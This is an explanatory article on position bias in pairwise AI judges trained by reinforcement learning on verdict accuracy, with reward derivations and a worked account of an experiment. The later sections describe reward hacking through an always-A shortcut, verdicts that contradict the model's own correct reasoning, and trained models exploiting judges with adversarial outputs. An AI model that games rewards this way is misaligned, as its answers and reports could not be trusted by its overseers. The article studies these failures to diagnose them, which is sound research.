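# Position bias in pairwise AI judges trained by reinforcement learning for verdict accuracy

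## What is a pairwise judge, and how is one trained on verdict accuracy alone?

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs which response is better. Developers use pairwise judges as a cheaper substitute for human raters, both to rank models and to supply rewards for training other models. Position bias, or slot preference, is a judge's tendency to pick the response in one position, first or second, more often than the quality of the responses justifies. Developers train many recent judges with reinforcement learning, in which a rule scores the model's outputs and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Often, the rule gives a verdict 1 if it names the response labeled as better in the training data, and 0 otherwise.

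### What the judge reads and writes

The judge receives the prompt and two responses, one in slot 1 and the other in slot 2, usually under neutral names such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges of this kind at Meta from two Llama models. The reasoning of most of their pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens (words or fragments of words). It included criteria for a good answer, the judge's own reference answer, and a comparison of the two responses.

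Some pairwise judges may declare a tie, and some score each response before the final ranking. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, so it has no slots and no slot preference.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. A judge's verdicts over many prompts can be combined to rank models, but comparing every model with every other takes many comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairings. The benchmark in *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each of ten models only with GPT-4o-mini. The better response in each comparison earns its model a point, and the totals give the ranking.

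### Where the labels come from

Training a judge requires pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better. Some labels come from human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer. Zheng and colleagues collected around 30,000 votes in the site's first month. Other datasets come from annotators, who often write a sentence or two explaining their choice.

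For tasks with a checkable answer, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Whitehouse and colleagues did this for 5,000 mathematics problems, using a generated solution that did not reach the known answer as the loser. Another 17,000 prompts came from real chat users and had no checkable answer. For these, the researchers had a language model write a distorted version of the user's instruction and answer that version, and they used the result as the loser. This label assumes that the answer serves the original request less well, which is plausible for most pairs but weaker than a check against a known solution.

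Some labels come from another AI model. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash label nearly 99,000 pairs in four Indian languages for their judge. They caution that they have not validated the judge against human preferences in those languages.

Whatever its source, the label marks one response as the winner, and the judge must answer with the slot that response is in. Swapping the two responses therefore changes the correct verdict from "slot 1" to "slot 2", or vice versa.

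### The accuracy reward

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, set the problem out formally. A training example consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$ in their slots, and a label $c^\star$ that is either A or B. The judge generates a text $\tau$ that ends in a verdict $c$. The accuracy reward is

$$R(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[c = c^\star],$$

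which equals 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Each order of a pair counts as a separate example with its own reward. Hong and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on this single signal as the dominant way to train judges.

Projects vary the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues tried subtracting reward for wrong verdicts and adding reward for correct formatting, but neither helped overall. Accuracy on one benchmark of objectively checkable answers went from 59.2% with the plain reward to 59.1% and 58.3%. *JURIST* (2026), which trains a judge to choose between candidate programs, separates format errors from wrong selections. Raj and colleagues depart furthest from the plain reward, and their judge is not trained on accuracy alone. They combine a bonus for the correct ranking with penalties for badly calibrated scores, scores that contradict the ranking, and unreadable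 verdicts.

### One training step with eight verdicts

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods trained a separate network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, so that each output competes with its siblings. The advantage of output $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

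$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the labelled winner is in slot 1 and the judge, given the same input eight times, picks slot 1 five times and slot 2 three times. The rewards are five 1s and three 0s. Their mean is 0.625, and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$.

| Verdict | Outputs | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
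|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 (correct) | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.77 |
| Slot 2 (wrong) | 3 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.29 |

The five positive advantages and the three negative ones sum to zero. For every token of every output, the update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability at sampling time. Maximising that product raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. After the step, the judge is more likely to answer "slot 1" on this input and to produce texts like the five correct ones, and less likely to produce texts like the other three.

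When rewards are 0 or 1, a case that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats separately, the advantages depend only on the share $q$ of correct outputs. A correct output receives $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. A correct verdict therefore gets a larger advantage when correct verdicts are rarer. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. *OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance changes the advantages in the example to +0.72 and −1.21 but keeps their signs the same.

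When all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the accuracy reward on that input. This happens often. When Raj and colleagues trained a judge, all samples chose the same side in 78% of groups. They included a calibration term in the reward partly to keep a learning signal in such groups.

### The reasoning earns nothing by itself

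GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in an output the same advantage. In the example above, each token of a careful comparison that ends in the wrong verdict, "slot 2", receives −1.29, while each token of a muddled one that ends in the correct verdict, "slot 1", receives +0.77, even if the verdict was a guess. Training therefore changes reasoning habits only indirectly, through how often they precede a correct verdict.

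This is practical because developers need only labels, not examples of good reasoning. However, the reward doesn't distinguish between parts of the judge's output. Hong and colleagues examined 102 judge outputs and found that the passages naming and defining the criteria for a good answer made up 16.7% of the tokens. An accuracy reward gives those passages the same credit as the surrounding text, and it leaves the annotators' written reasons unused. They tested an alternative in which a copy of the judge that sees the annotator's reason guides the judge token by token. This beat accuracy-only training by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories, while accuracy-only training stayed competitive on objective ones such as mathematics and code. The experiment concerns criteria rather than answer positions, but it suggests that rewarding only correct verdicts leaves parts of the judging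 process poorly specified.

Zhang and colleagues apply their reward-based loss only to the token that states the verdict, since the reward depends on that token alone. For the rest of the text, they train the judge to imitate sampled judgments that reached the right verdict.

### Slot preference and flips

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When the GPT-3.5 answer was in slot 1, GPT-4 called it more detailed and superior. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 favoured the Vicuna answer. It chose slot 1 both times, so it chose a different response each time, which is called a flip. A judge that stayed with the same response would have chosen slot 1 and then, after the swap, slot 2.

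A single verdict that changes when the two answers swap places is weak evidence of a slot preference, since verdicts on close answers may vary for no systematic reason. A slot preference is a pattern over many pairs, and the standard way to look for it is a swap test, in which the judge compares every pair in both orders.

The pattern predates reinforcement learning on verdicts. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested three models that had only been prompted to judge. For each of 80 questions they generated two answers from the same model, GPT-3.5, so that neither answer had a built-in advantage. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30.0% of all cases and the second in 5.0%, while Claude-v1 favoured the first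 in 75.0% and the second in none. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2% and made it favour the second answer more often than the first, so part of its original bias came from the label "Assistant A" rather than the position. The test was deliberately hard, with answers that even people sometimes could not tell apart, and Zheng and colleagues found less bias in some other comparisons. They suspected that the training data or the left-to-right design of language models caused the bias, but did not investigate further.

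Later models also show position bias. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark in which judges pick the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in writing proofs, scored 94.9% and 9.8%, close to what a judge would score by always choosing the first proof. GPT-4o favoured the second proof. The direction of the bias thus depends on the model, and reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that is already biased. Before any judge training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for the smaller of the two judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained, changed its choice after a swap on 44.1% of pairs in one benchmark and 37.4% in another.

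### What a slot preference costs when verdicts are rewards

Many developers train chat models against a judge because no program can check whether an open-ended answer is helpful. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge with 235 billion parameters that reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a pairwise judge first on example judgments and then with GRPO, and uses it to train other models. Those models scored very well on a public benchmark, partly because they learned to write adversarial outputs that exploit judges' weaknesses.

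A slot preference makes a response's reward depend partly on its position, which the model that wrote it does not control. If a judge picks slot 1 in 65% of comparisons between equally good responses, the response in slot 1 has an expected reward of 0.65 and the other 0.35, and GRPO converts the gap into advantages as if it reflected quality. If slots are assigned at random, the errors average out over many comparisons but add noise to the training signal. If one kind of response always appears first, the error is systematic and more data will not remove it. The harm to the final model is harder to predict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate judgments from pointwise judges did not always produce better models.

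Developers who use judges this way often balance the slots. *SERL* (2025), in which a model judges its own responses, samples several verdicts for each pair and swaps the order in half of them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges the responses to a prompt in a ring and compares each one only with its successor, so every response is judged once in each slot. Raj and colleagues used a ring in a 2026 training run with 16 responses per prompt, which took 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. They describe placing each response once in each slot as cancelling position bias. The bias cancels exactly only if it is equally strong in both of a response's comparisons. If the judge favors slot 1, a response placed there against a close rival and in slot 2 against a much weaker one may gain more from the first placement than it loses from the second. The ring also does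 not change the judge, which keeps any position bias it learned in training.

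## Why can a reward for correct verdicts leave or create a slot preference?

If a judge can tell which response is better, the accuracy reward favours the right verdict in either order. If it cannot tell, it must still pick a slot, and its guess is right about half the time. A correct guess gets the same reward as a correct verdict based on comparing the responses, so the reward has little influence on how the judge guesses. A habit of guessing slot 1 can therefore survive training, and if the labels name slot 1 more often than slot 2, training can create the habit.

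Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for judges than for models that solve mathematics problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that unsound reasoning rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem because there are many possible answers, whereas a pairwise comparison has only two possible verdicts. Developers often drop multiple-choice and true/false questions from mathematics training for this reason, but they cannot drop the two-way choice from a pairwise comparison. Wang and colleagues checked judges' critiques against human ones and found flawed critiques behind 44% of correct verdicts from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures suggest that many rewarded verdicts rest on weak grounds, but a flawed critique does not prove that the judge guessed.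 A language model scored the critiques by their overlap with the human's main points, and a judge may have a good reason that the human did not mention.

### Three ways to guess

Suppose a judge can tell which response wins in 60% of pairs (the clear pairs) and has no useful information about the other 40% (the unclear pairs). In both groups, the winner is in slot 1 half the time.

On unclear pairs, the judge could always pick slot 1, toss a fresh coin each time, or choose by an irrelevant feature of the text, such as which response starts with the earlier letter of the alphabet. With the last habit, it picks the same response even when the two swap places. Each habit is right on half of the unclear pairs, which adds 20 percentage points of accuracy to the 60 from the clear pairs. The habits differ in their flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge flips.

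| Guessing habit | Accuracy, winner in slot 1 | Accuracy, winner in slot 2 | Overall accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slot 1 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Fresh coin toss | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Follows the response | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Only the first habit is a slot preference. The judge that tosses a coin favours neither slot, but it changes its verdict on half of the unclear pairs when the answers swap slots. The third judge never changes its verdict after a swap, although it has no more information about the unclear pairs than the other two.

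A judge can also have a partial slot preference. If it picks slot 1 with probability $q$ on an unclear pair, independently in each order, its verdict flips between orders with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. That is 50% for random guessing ($q = 0.5$), 54.5% at $q = 0.65$ and 90.5% at $q = 0.95$. A mild slot preference thus adds few flips to those that random guessing already causes.

Since all three habits have the same accuracy, they earn the same average reward. Showing each pair in both orders does not change this if each order is rewarded separately. On an unclear pair, the judge that always picks slot 1 earns 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The judge that picks the same response in both orders earns either 1 both times or 0 both times, and the judge that tosses a coin is right half the time. All three average one point per pair. In *J4R*, a 2025 paper on training judges, Xu, Zhou and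 colleagues at Salesforce note that when a dataset contains both orders as separate examples, nothing links them during training. A reward that depended on both verdicts could separate the habits.

A reward can be correct on every training example and still be consistent with several policies, as Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They studied an extreme case in which the correct answer was always option A.

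### The push from one training step

Equal average rewards do not determine how training changes the judge, because GRPO updates it from sampled verdicts. For the invented judge, we can derive the direction of the average update if we assume large groups and ignore clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks slot 1 on an unclear pair, and let $p$ be the share of unclear pairs whose winner is in slot 1. The log-odds of slot 1 are $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so a higher $z$ means a higher $q$.

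If the winner is in slot 1, the advantages are, as before, $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for a slot-1 verdict and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for a slot-2 verdict. The update multiplies each advantage by the derivative of the verdict's log-probability with respect to $z$, which is $1-q$ for slot 1 and $-q$ for slot 2. Weighting the two products by how often each verdict occurs gives

$$q\sqrt{\tfrac{1-q}{q}}\,(1-q) + (1-q)\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\right)(-q) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

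Both terms are positive, because reinforcing slot-1 verdicts and discouraging slot-2 verdicts both raise $z$. If the winner is in slot 2, the push has the same size and the opposite sign. Averaged over unclear pairs, the push is

$$p\sqrt{q(1-q)} - (1-p)\sqrt{q(1-q)} = (2p-1)\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The factor $2p-1$, which depends only on the labels, sets the direction. The factor $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which depends on how strongly the judge already prefers one slot, affects the speed.

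*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related result for GRPO with an unreliable grader. The direction of learning depends on how often the grader rewards good outputs minus how often it rewards bad ones. Good outputs take over if this difference is positive, bad outputs take over if it is negative, and there is no systematic change if it is zero. For unclear pairs, a slot-1 verdict earns a reward with probability $p$ and a slot-2 verdict with probability $1-p$, so the difference is $2p-1$. Learning speeds differ between the two settings because Rad and colleagues assume a separate grading error for each output, while all the verdicts in a judge's group share one label. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. As they had predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and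 fell when it was negative.

### Creating a preference and failing to correct one

When $p = 0.5$, the average push is zero whatever the value of $q$. On average, then, balanced labels don't push a judge toward a slot preference or away from one it already has, such as picking slot 1 on 90% of unclear pairs. The lack of correction matters in practice because judges usually start from models that are already biased.

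At $p = 0.6$, always picking slot 1 is right on 60% of unclear pairs instead of 50%, which raises the judge's overall accuracy from 80% to 84%. Training pushes the judge towards slot 1 as long as $q$ is below 1, so the judge does not settle at picking slot 1 60% of the time, which would be right on only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of unclear pairs. A 60:40 split gives a push one-fifth as strong as data in which the winner is always in slot 1, but both lead to the same habit. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, noise likewise changes how fast training reaches its end point but not the end point itself, as long as the difference stays positive.

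These two failures need different remedies. When unbalanced labels create a slot preference, balancing them removes the cause. An inherited preference must be counteracted, and balanced labels do not do that on unclear pairs.

Training may strengthen an inherited slot preference even on clear pairs. Rad and colleagues found that when several kinds of output earn the same reward on a prompt, their model of GRPO converges on the one that was most common at the start. When the winner is in slot 1, a careful comparison and a preference for slot 1 lead to the same verdict, so training on that input may strengthen the preference if it was more common at the start. When the order is reversed, only the comparison leads to the correct verdict, so it earns a higher average reward over both orders. On an unclear pair, the judge has no successful comparison for training to reinforce.

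### Stalled groups

A strong slot preference also slows its own correction, because the judge rarely produces the other verdict. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability that all $G$ outputs in a group earn the same reward. For a judge that picks slot 1 with probability $q$, it is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

The judge learns nothing from such a group, whichever slot is labeled correct. The table shows how this affects the invented judge. The last two columns give the size of the push from a pair with a known label, before pushes in opposite directions cancel.

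| Probability of slot 1 | Identical groups of eight | Push, large groups | Push, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 17% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At $q = 0.95$, about two-thirds of groups contain only identical verdicts and so give no gradient, and the average push is about a quarter of what it is at $q = 0.5$. If a developer notices the preference and adds data in which slot 2 wins 60% of the unclear pairs, the push works against the preference but starts out weak. At $q = 1$ there is no push, because training cannot reinforce a verdict that the judge never gives. Larger groups help. At $q = 0.95$, the share of groups with identical verdicts falls to 44% with 16 outputs and 19% with 32.

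Stalling also makes it harder for the judge to learn to pick the winner in unclear pairs. If it picks slot 1 in every sample, it produces no successful analysis for GRPO to reinforce when the winner is in slot 2. Some of the unanimous groups that Raj and colleagues reported may have come from pairs the judge reliably got right, so the share of unanimous groups alone doesn't show whether the judge has learned to pick the winner or is always guessing the same slot.

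Mahrooghi and colleagues derive the same square-root factor for mathematics problems, with $q$ as the chance of a correct answer, though they caution that their analysis is a simplified intuition. They use the factor to choose training questions. A small second model predicts which questions will produce the most varied rewards, and the main model trains on those. In their mathematics experiments, this method matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy in up to 78% fewer steps. Applied to a judge, it would tend to skip pairs on which the judge almost always picks the same slot, because their rewards hardly vary within a group, so it could make training more efficient without correcting the slot preference.

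### Labels that balance only overall

Whether the reward favors a slot on unclear pairs depends on the labels of those pairs, not of the whole dataset. Suppose 40% of pairs are unclear, and the winner is in slot 1 in 60% of the unclear pairs and 43.3% of the clear ones. Slot 1 then holds the winner in about 50% of all pairs, but the judge still earns more reward by guessing slot 1 when a pair is unclear.

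An imbalance can also differ between kinds of pair. For example, half of the unclear pairs might concern code and have the winner in slot 1 80% of the time, while the other half concern casual conversation and have it there only 20% of the time. This could happen if a developer merges a dataset that usually lists the preferred answer first with one that usually lists it last. A judge that guesses slot 1 for code and slot 2 for conversation would be right on 80% of the unclear pairs. When shown new pairs in both orders, it would change its choice of answer with the order on every unclear pair, but it would still pick each slot equally often overall. A count of its verdicts would show no slot preference unless someone counted code and conversation separately.

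Random slot assignment avoids systematic imbalances but not accidental ones. A split of 60:40 or worse, in either direction, occurs by chance about 36% of the time among 30 pairs and about 6% of the time among 100. A small category in a large dataset can therefore favour one slot even when the overall count is almost even. The effect may be small if the judge cannot recognise the category or sees too few examples to learn the imbalance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that randomises the response order when collecting rewards.

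Including both orders of every pair gives a stronger guarantee. Each pair then appears twice, once with the winner in each slot, so $p$ is exactly 0.5 in any category that depends only on the prompt and the two responses. This removes the reason to learn a new slot preference but does not correct one the judge already has. Xu and colleagues list balanced labels and both-order data as the usual remedies in judge training, and observe that judges still become less consistent as tasks get harder.

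### Better discrimination and fewer flips

A judge that learns to tell responses apart guesses on fewer pairs, so it should flip less often even without a special reward. If the invented judge's share of clear pairs rises from 60% to 80% and it keeps picking slot 1 on the rest, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and its flip rate falls from 40% to 20%.

Despite this improvement, the judge still picks slot 1 on every unclear pair. On a harder test, where it can tell the winner on only 30% of pairs, it would flip on the other 70%. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that they were much less consistent on the one that tested difficult reasoning. They interpret the inconsistency as random guessing. A fixed slot preference would also produce it, and only a slot preference can explain flips on more than half of the pairs where a judge is guessing.

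Flips can also increase while accuracy improves. Suppose a judge initially guesses at random on 40% of pairs and gets the rest right. Training reduces the pairs it can't judge to 25%, but teaches it to pick slot 1 on all of them. On balanced test data, its accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5% and its flip rate rises from 20% to 25%. Training labels that slightly favor slot 1 could cause such a change.

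A better argument for expecting training to help comes from the many pairs between clear and unclear, where the judge has some information but not enough to be certain. Suppose a slot preference makes the judge right 95% of the time when the winner is in slot 1 and only 60% of the time when the winner is in slot 2. In large groups, winners in slot 1 push the log-odds of slot 1 up by $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.22$, and winners in slot 2 push them down by $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.49$. With balanced labels, the average push is about 0.14 away from slot 1. The accuracy reward therefore works against the preference on these pairs, because the push is larger from the order in which the judge does worse.

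The cause of the preference determines whether this correction reaches the unclear pairs. If the judge has a general tendency towards slot 1, reducing it on partly clear pairs should reduce it everywhere. If the judge favours slot 1 only when it finds no difference between the responses, training on partly clear pairs may leave that habit in place. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains judges partly on their own consistency, found that a plain fine-tuning baseline improved its measure of position bias by only 1.4. It suggests that models learn shallow links between prompts and answers on hard examples.

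### What the model leaves out

The invented judge has a separate probability for unclear pairs, but a real judge uses the same parameters for every pair. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe how an update from one output affects another. To a first approximation, the log-probability of output $i$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\tau_i) \approx \eta A_j\, U_i^\top U_j,$$

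where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the advantage of output $j$, and $U_i$ and $U_j$ are the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. If the gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing one output also makes the other more likely. On mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that solutions using the same method were linked in this way much more strongly than solutions using different methods. They compared outputs for the same problem, but the approximation also applies across inputs. A judge's texts that favour slot 1 for similar reasons could therefore reinforce one another across pairs, which would spread a preference from one kind of pair to another, or spread its correction. Shared parameters may also let the judge memorise individual training pairs, which raises training accuracy without changing how it guesses on new ones.

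The model also reduces the judge's reasoning to a single probability, but in practice the verdict may be almost certain by the end of the written analysis. Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning averages over many such analyses, while training on fixed examples raises the probability of the verdict after one given text. A slot preference could therefore lie in the analysis, for example a habit of treating the first response as the standard for the second. GRPO can strengthen or weaken that habit without changing how the judge turns an analysis into a verdict.

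Sampling noise matters most when the average push is zero. Individual groups still push the judge towards one slot or the other, and these pushes cancel only on average. Over a finite training run $q$ can therefore drift, and on unclear pairs nothing pulls it back. When $q$ is near 0 or 1, most groups give no push, so a judge that drifts there tends to stay. Two training runs on the same balanced data could in principle end with opposite preferences.

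Clipping may also strengthen a slot preference. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models with random rewards, for which the average advantage in GRPO is zero. Clipping still made the models' outputs more deterministic. Labels on unclear pairs resemble random rewards, because nothing the judge can detect predicts them. But every output in a group shares one label, so the result may not carry over directly. If it does, balanced training could turn a mild slot preference into a strong one by making the judge guess the same slot more consistently.

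The penalty for drifting from the reference model, known as the KL penalty, tends to preserve whatever preference that model had. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for ordinary reinforcement learning with such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For unclear pairs, the average reward is $p$ for slot 1 and $1-p$ for slot 2, so the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing slot 1 by $e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$. With balanced labels this factor is 1, and the judge keeps the preference it started with. At $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 7.4, which takes a judge with no preference to picking slot 1 88% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards,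 so its exact figures would differ.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) analysed GRPO itself with this penalty and found that the success rate on a prompt settles above its starting value, at a level that depends on the reference model. A judge that cannot tell the two orders of an unclear pair apart can raise its success in one order only by lowering it in the other, so the result does not apply to both orders of such a pair.

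A strong enough penalty can limit a preference that unbalanced labels create, but many developers use a weak one. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001. At that value, the formula puts almost all the probability on slot 1 even when the labels are only slightly unbalanced. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a fixed penalty similarly fails to prevent concentration on one strategy once the difference in rewards is large enough relative to $\beta$.

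## What happens when the correct answer always sits in the same position during training?

Training data is most unbalanced when the labelled winner is always in slot 1. Mishra and colleagues tested this case in August 2026, using multiple-choice mathematics questions instead of pairs of responses. Several of their models learned to answer A to almost everything, including questions they had just worked out correctly.

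### The design

The researchers started from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes in the working. After filtering, 1,266 training questions remained. In one version of the data the correct answer was always option A, and in the other it was placed randomly among A, B, C and D. The two versions were otherwise identical, and neither contained a wrong label.

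The team trained ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.x and Gemma 3 families. They used GRPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and planned three runs per model with different random seeds. Models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for correct formatting, but not for their reasoning. The team tested them on 135 new questions with the options in random order.

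Training had three stages. The models first answered with a letter alone, then gave the letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage reasoned before answering. Starting with the letter alone may have made the shortcut easier to learn, because a small model can rarely solve a word problem without writing out the steps, while guessing A was rewarded every time. Pairwise judges are usually trained from the start to reason before giving a verdict.

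### Accuracy near chance

After training on shuffled questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the shuffled test right and chose A on 33% of questions. When the correct answer was always A during training, its accuracy was 26%, close to the roughly 25% a model would get by always answering A, and it chose A on 99% of questions. Between the same two training conditions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31% and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

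The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy and chose A at a normal rate. Size alone does not explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B was the second-largest model in the study. One possible reason is that when a model already solves nearly every question, it produces groups of all-correct answers, which provide no training signal for GRPO. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The preference for A grew during training, so it was not simply left over from the original models. How quickly it grew varied between models and between runs of the same model.

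### The right number and the wrong letter

Some models could still do the mathematics. In one example, juice box B costs $5 more than box A, box C costs $7 more than box A, and the model must find how much more C costs than B. The biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, but selected option A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues use the term "reasoning-answer decoupling" for cases like this, where the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option, usually A.

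Two checks measured decoupling. A numeric check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and GPT-4.1-mini separately judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of test questions with decoupling, averaged over runs. "Recovered" models had further training on shuffled questions after the always-A training.

| Model | Numeric: shuffled | Numeric: always A | Numeric: recovered | GPT-4.1-mini: shuffled | GPT-4.1-mini: always A | GPT-4.1-mini: recovered |
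|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The two measures give different effect sizes, most of all for Qwen2.5-3B. The numeric check is strict and misses solutions that reach the right answer and then mention another number. GPT-4.1-mini may count too many cases. Even after shuffled training, it found decoupling on 31% of questions for Gemma 3-1B, compared with 6% for the numeric check. Both measures still show a large rise in decoupling for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. Llama 3.2-1B shows none, probably because it seldom reached the right number.

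In these three models, much of the preference for A appeared in the step from reasoning to answer. If the same happens in a judge, it could favour the response in slot 2 in its written comparison but choose slot 1 in its verdict. A developer would miss this by reading only the reasoning, but could find it by checking whether the logged verdicts match the conclusions of the reasoning.

### Questions outside the training task

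The bias toward A also appeared in other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. The Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on always-A data chose A on 72–80% of them, compared with 24–32% for those trained on shuffled data. One run of Qwen2.5-3B went from 34% to 82%. Because the test had only 50 questions, these figures are more reliable evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

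In a further test, closer to a pairwise comparison, the models had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The researchers sampled 50 answers for each order of the options. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. The original model and the one trained on shuffled data chose it in 4% and 0%. Since only the order changed, the biased model was choosing by position, not from a preference for the harmful text. However, the test used a single prompt, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option.

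### Recovery after shuffled training

Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 GRPO steps on the shuffled questions. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely from decoupling. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on average, but its runs differed widely. On MMLU, two of its runs still chose A about 84% of the time, and two runs of Llama 3.2-3B did so 76% and 72% of the time. The recovered Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A.

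Uneven recovery is consistent with the stalling described earlier, because a model that almost always picks A produces few other answers for training to reinforce. The correction may also not carry over to other subjects. Shuffled mathematics questions reward a model for following its own calculation, but give it no direct practice at choosing options in biology or logic. A developer who tests only on the kind of task used for retraining could therefore conclude too early that the preference for A is gone.

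### How far this carries over to pairwise judges

Apart from the formatting term, the reward has the same form as the one Hong and colleagues describe for pairwise judges. A judge trained on a biased dataset could therefore learn the same kind of habit, but three differences affect how strong the habit would be.

If the correct answer is always A, choosing A every time raises a guesser's success rate from 25% to 100% when there are four options. With two options, the rate rises from 50% to 100%, so the gain from this shortcut is smaller.

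The always-A data also never penalised the shortcut. A dataset in which slot 1 holds 60% of winners penalises it on every clear pair whose winner is in slot 2. A partial imbalance should therefore mostly affect unclear pairs and leave verdicts on clear pairs intact, which would make decoupling rarer than in the experiment.

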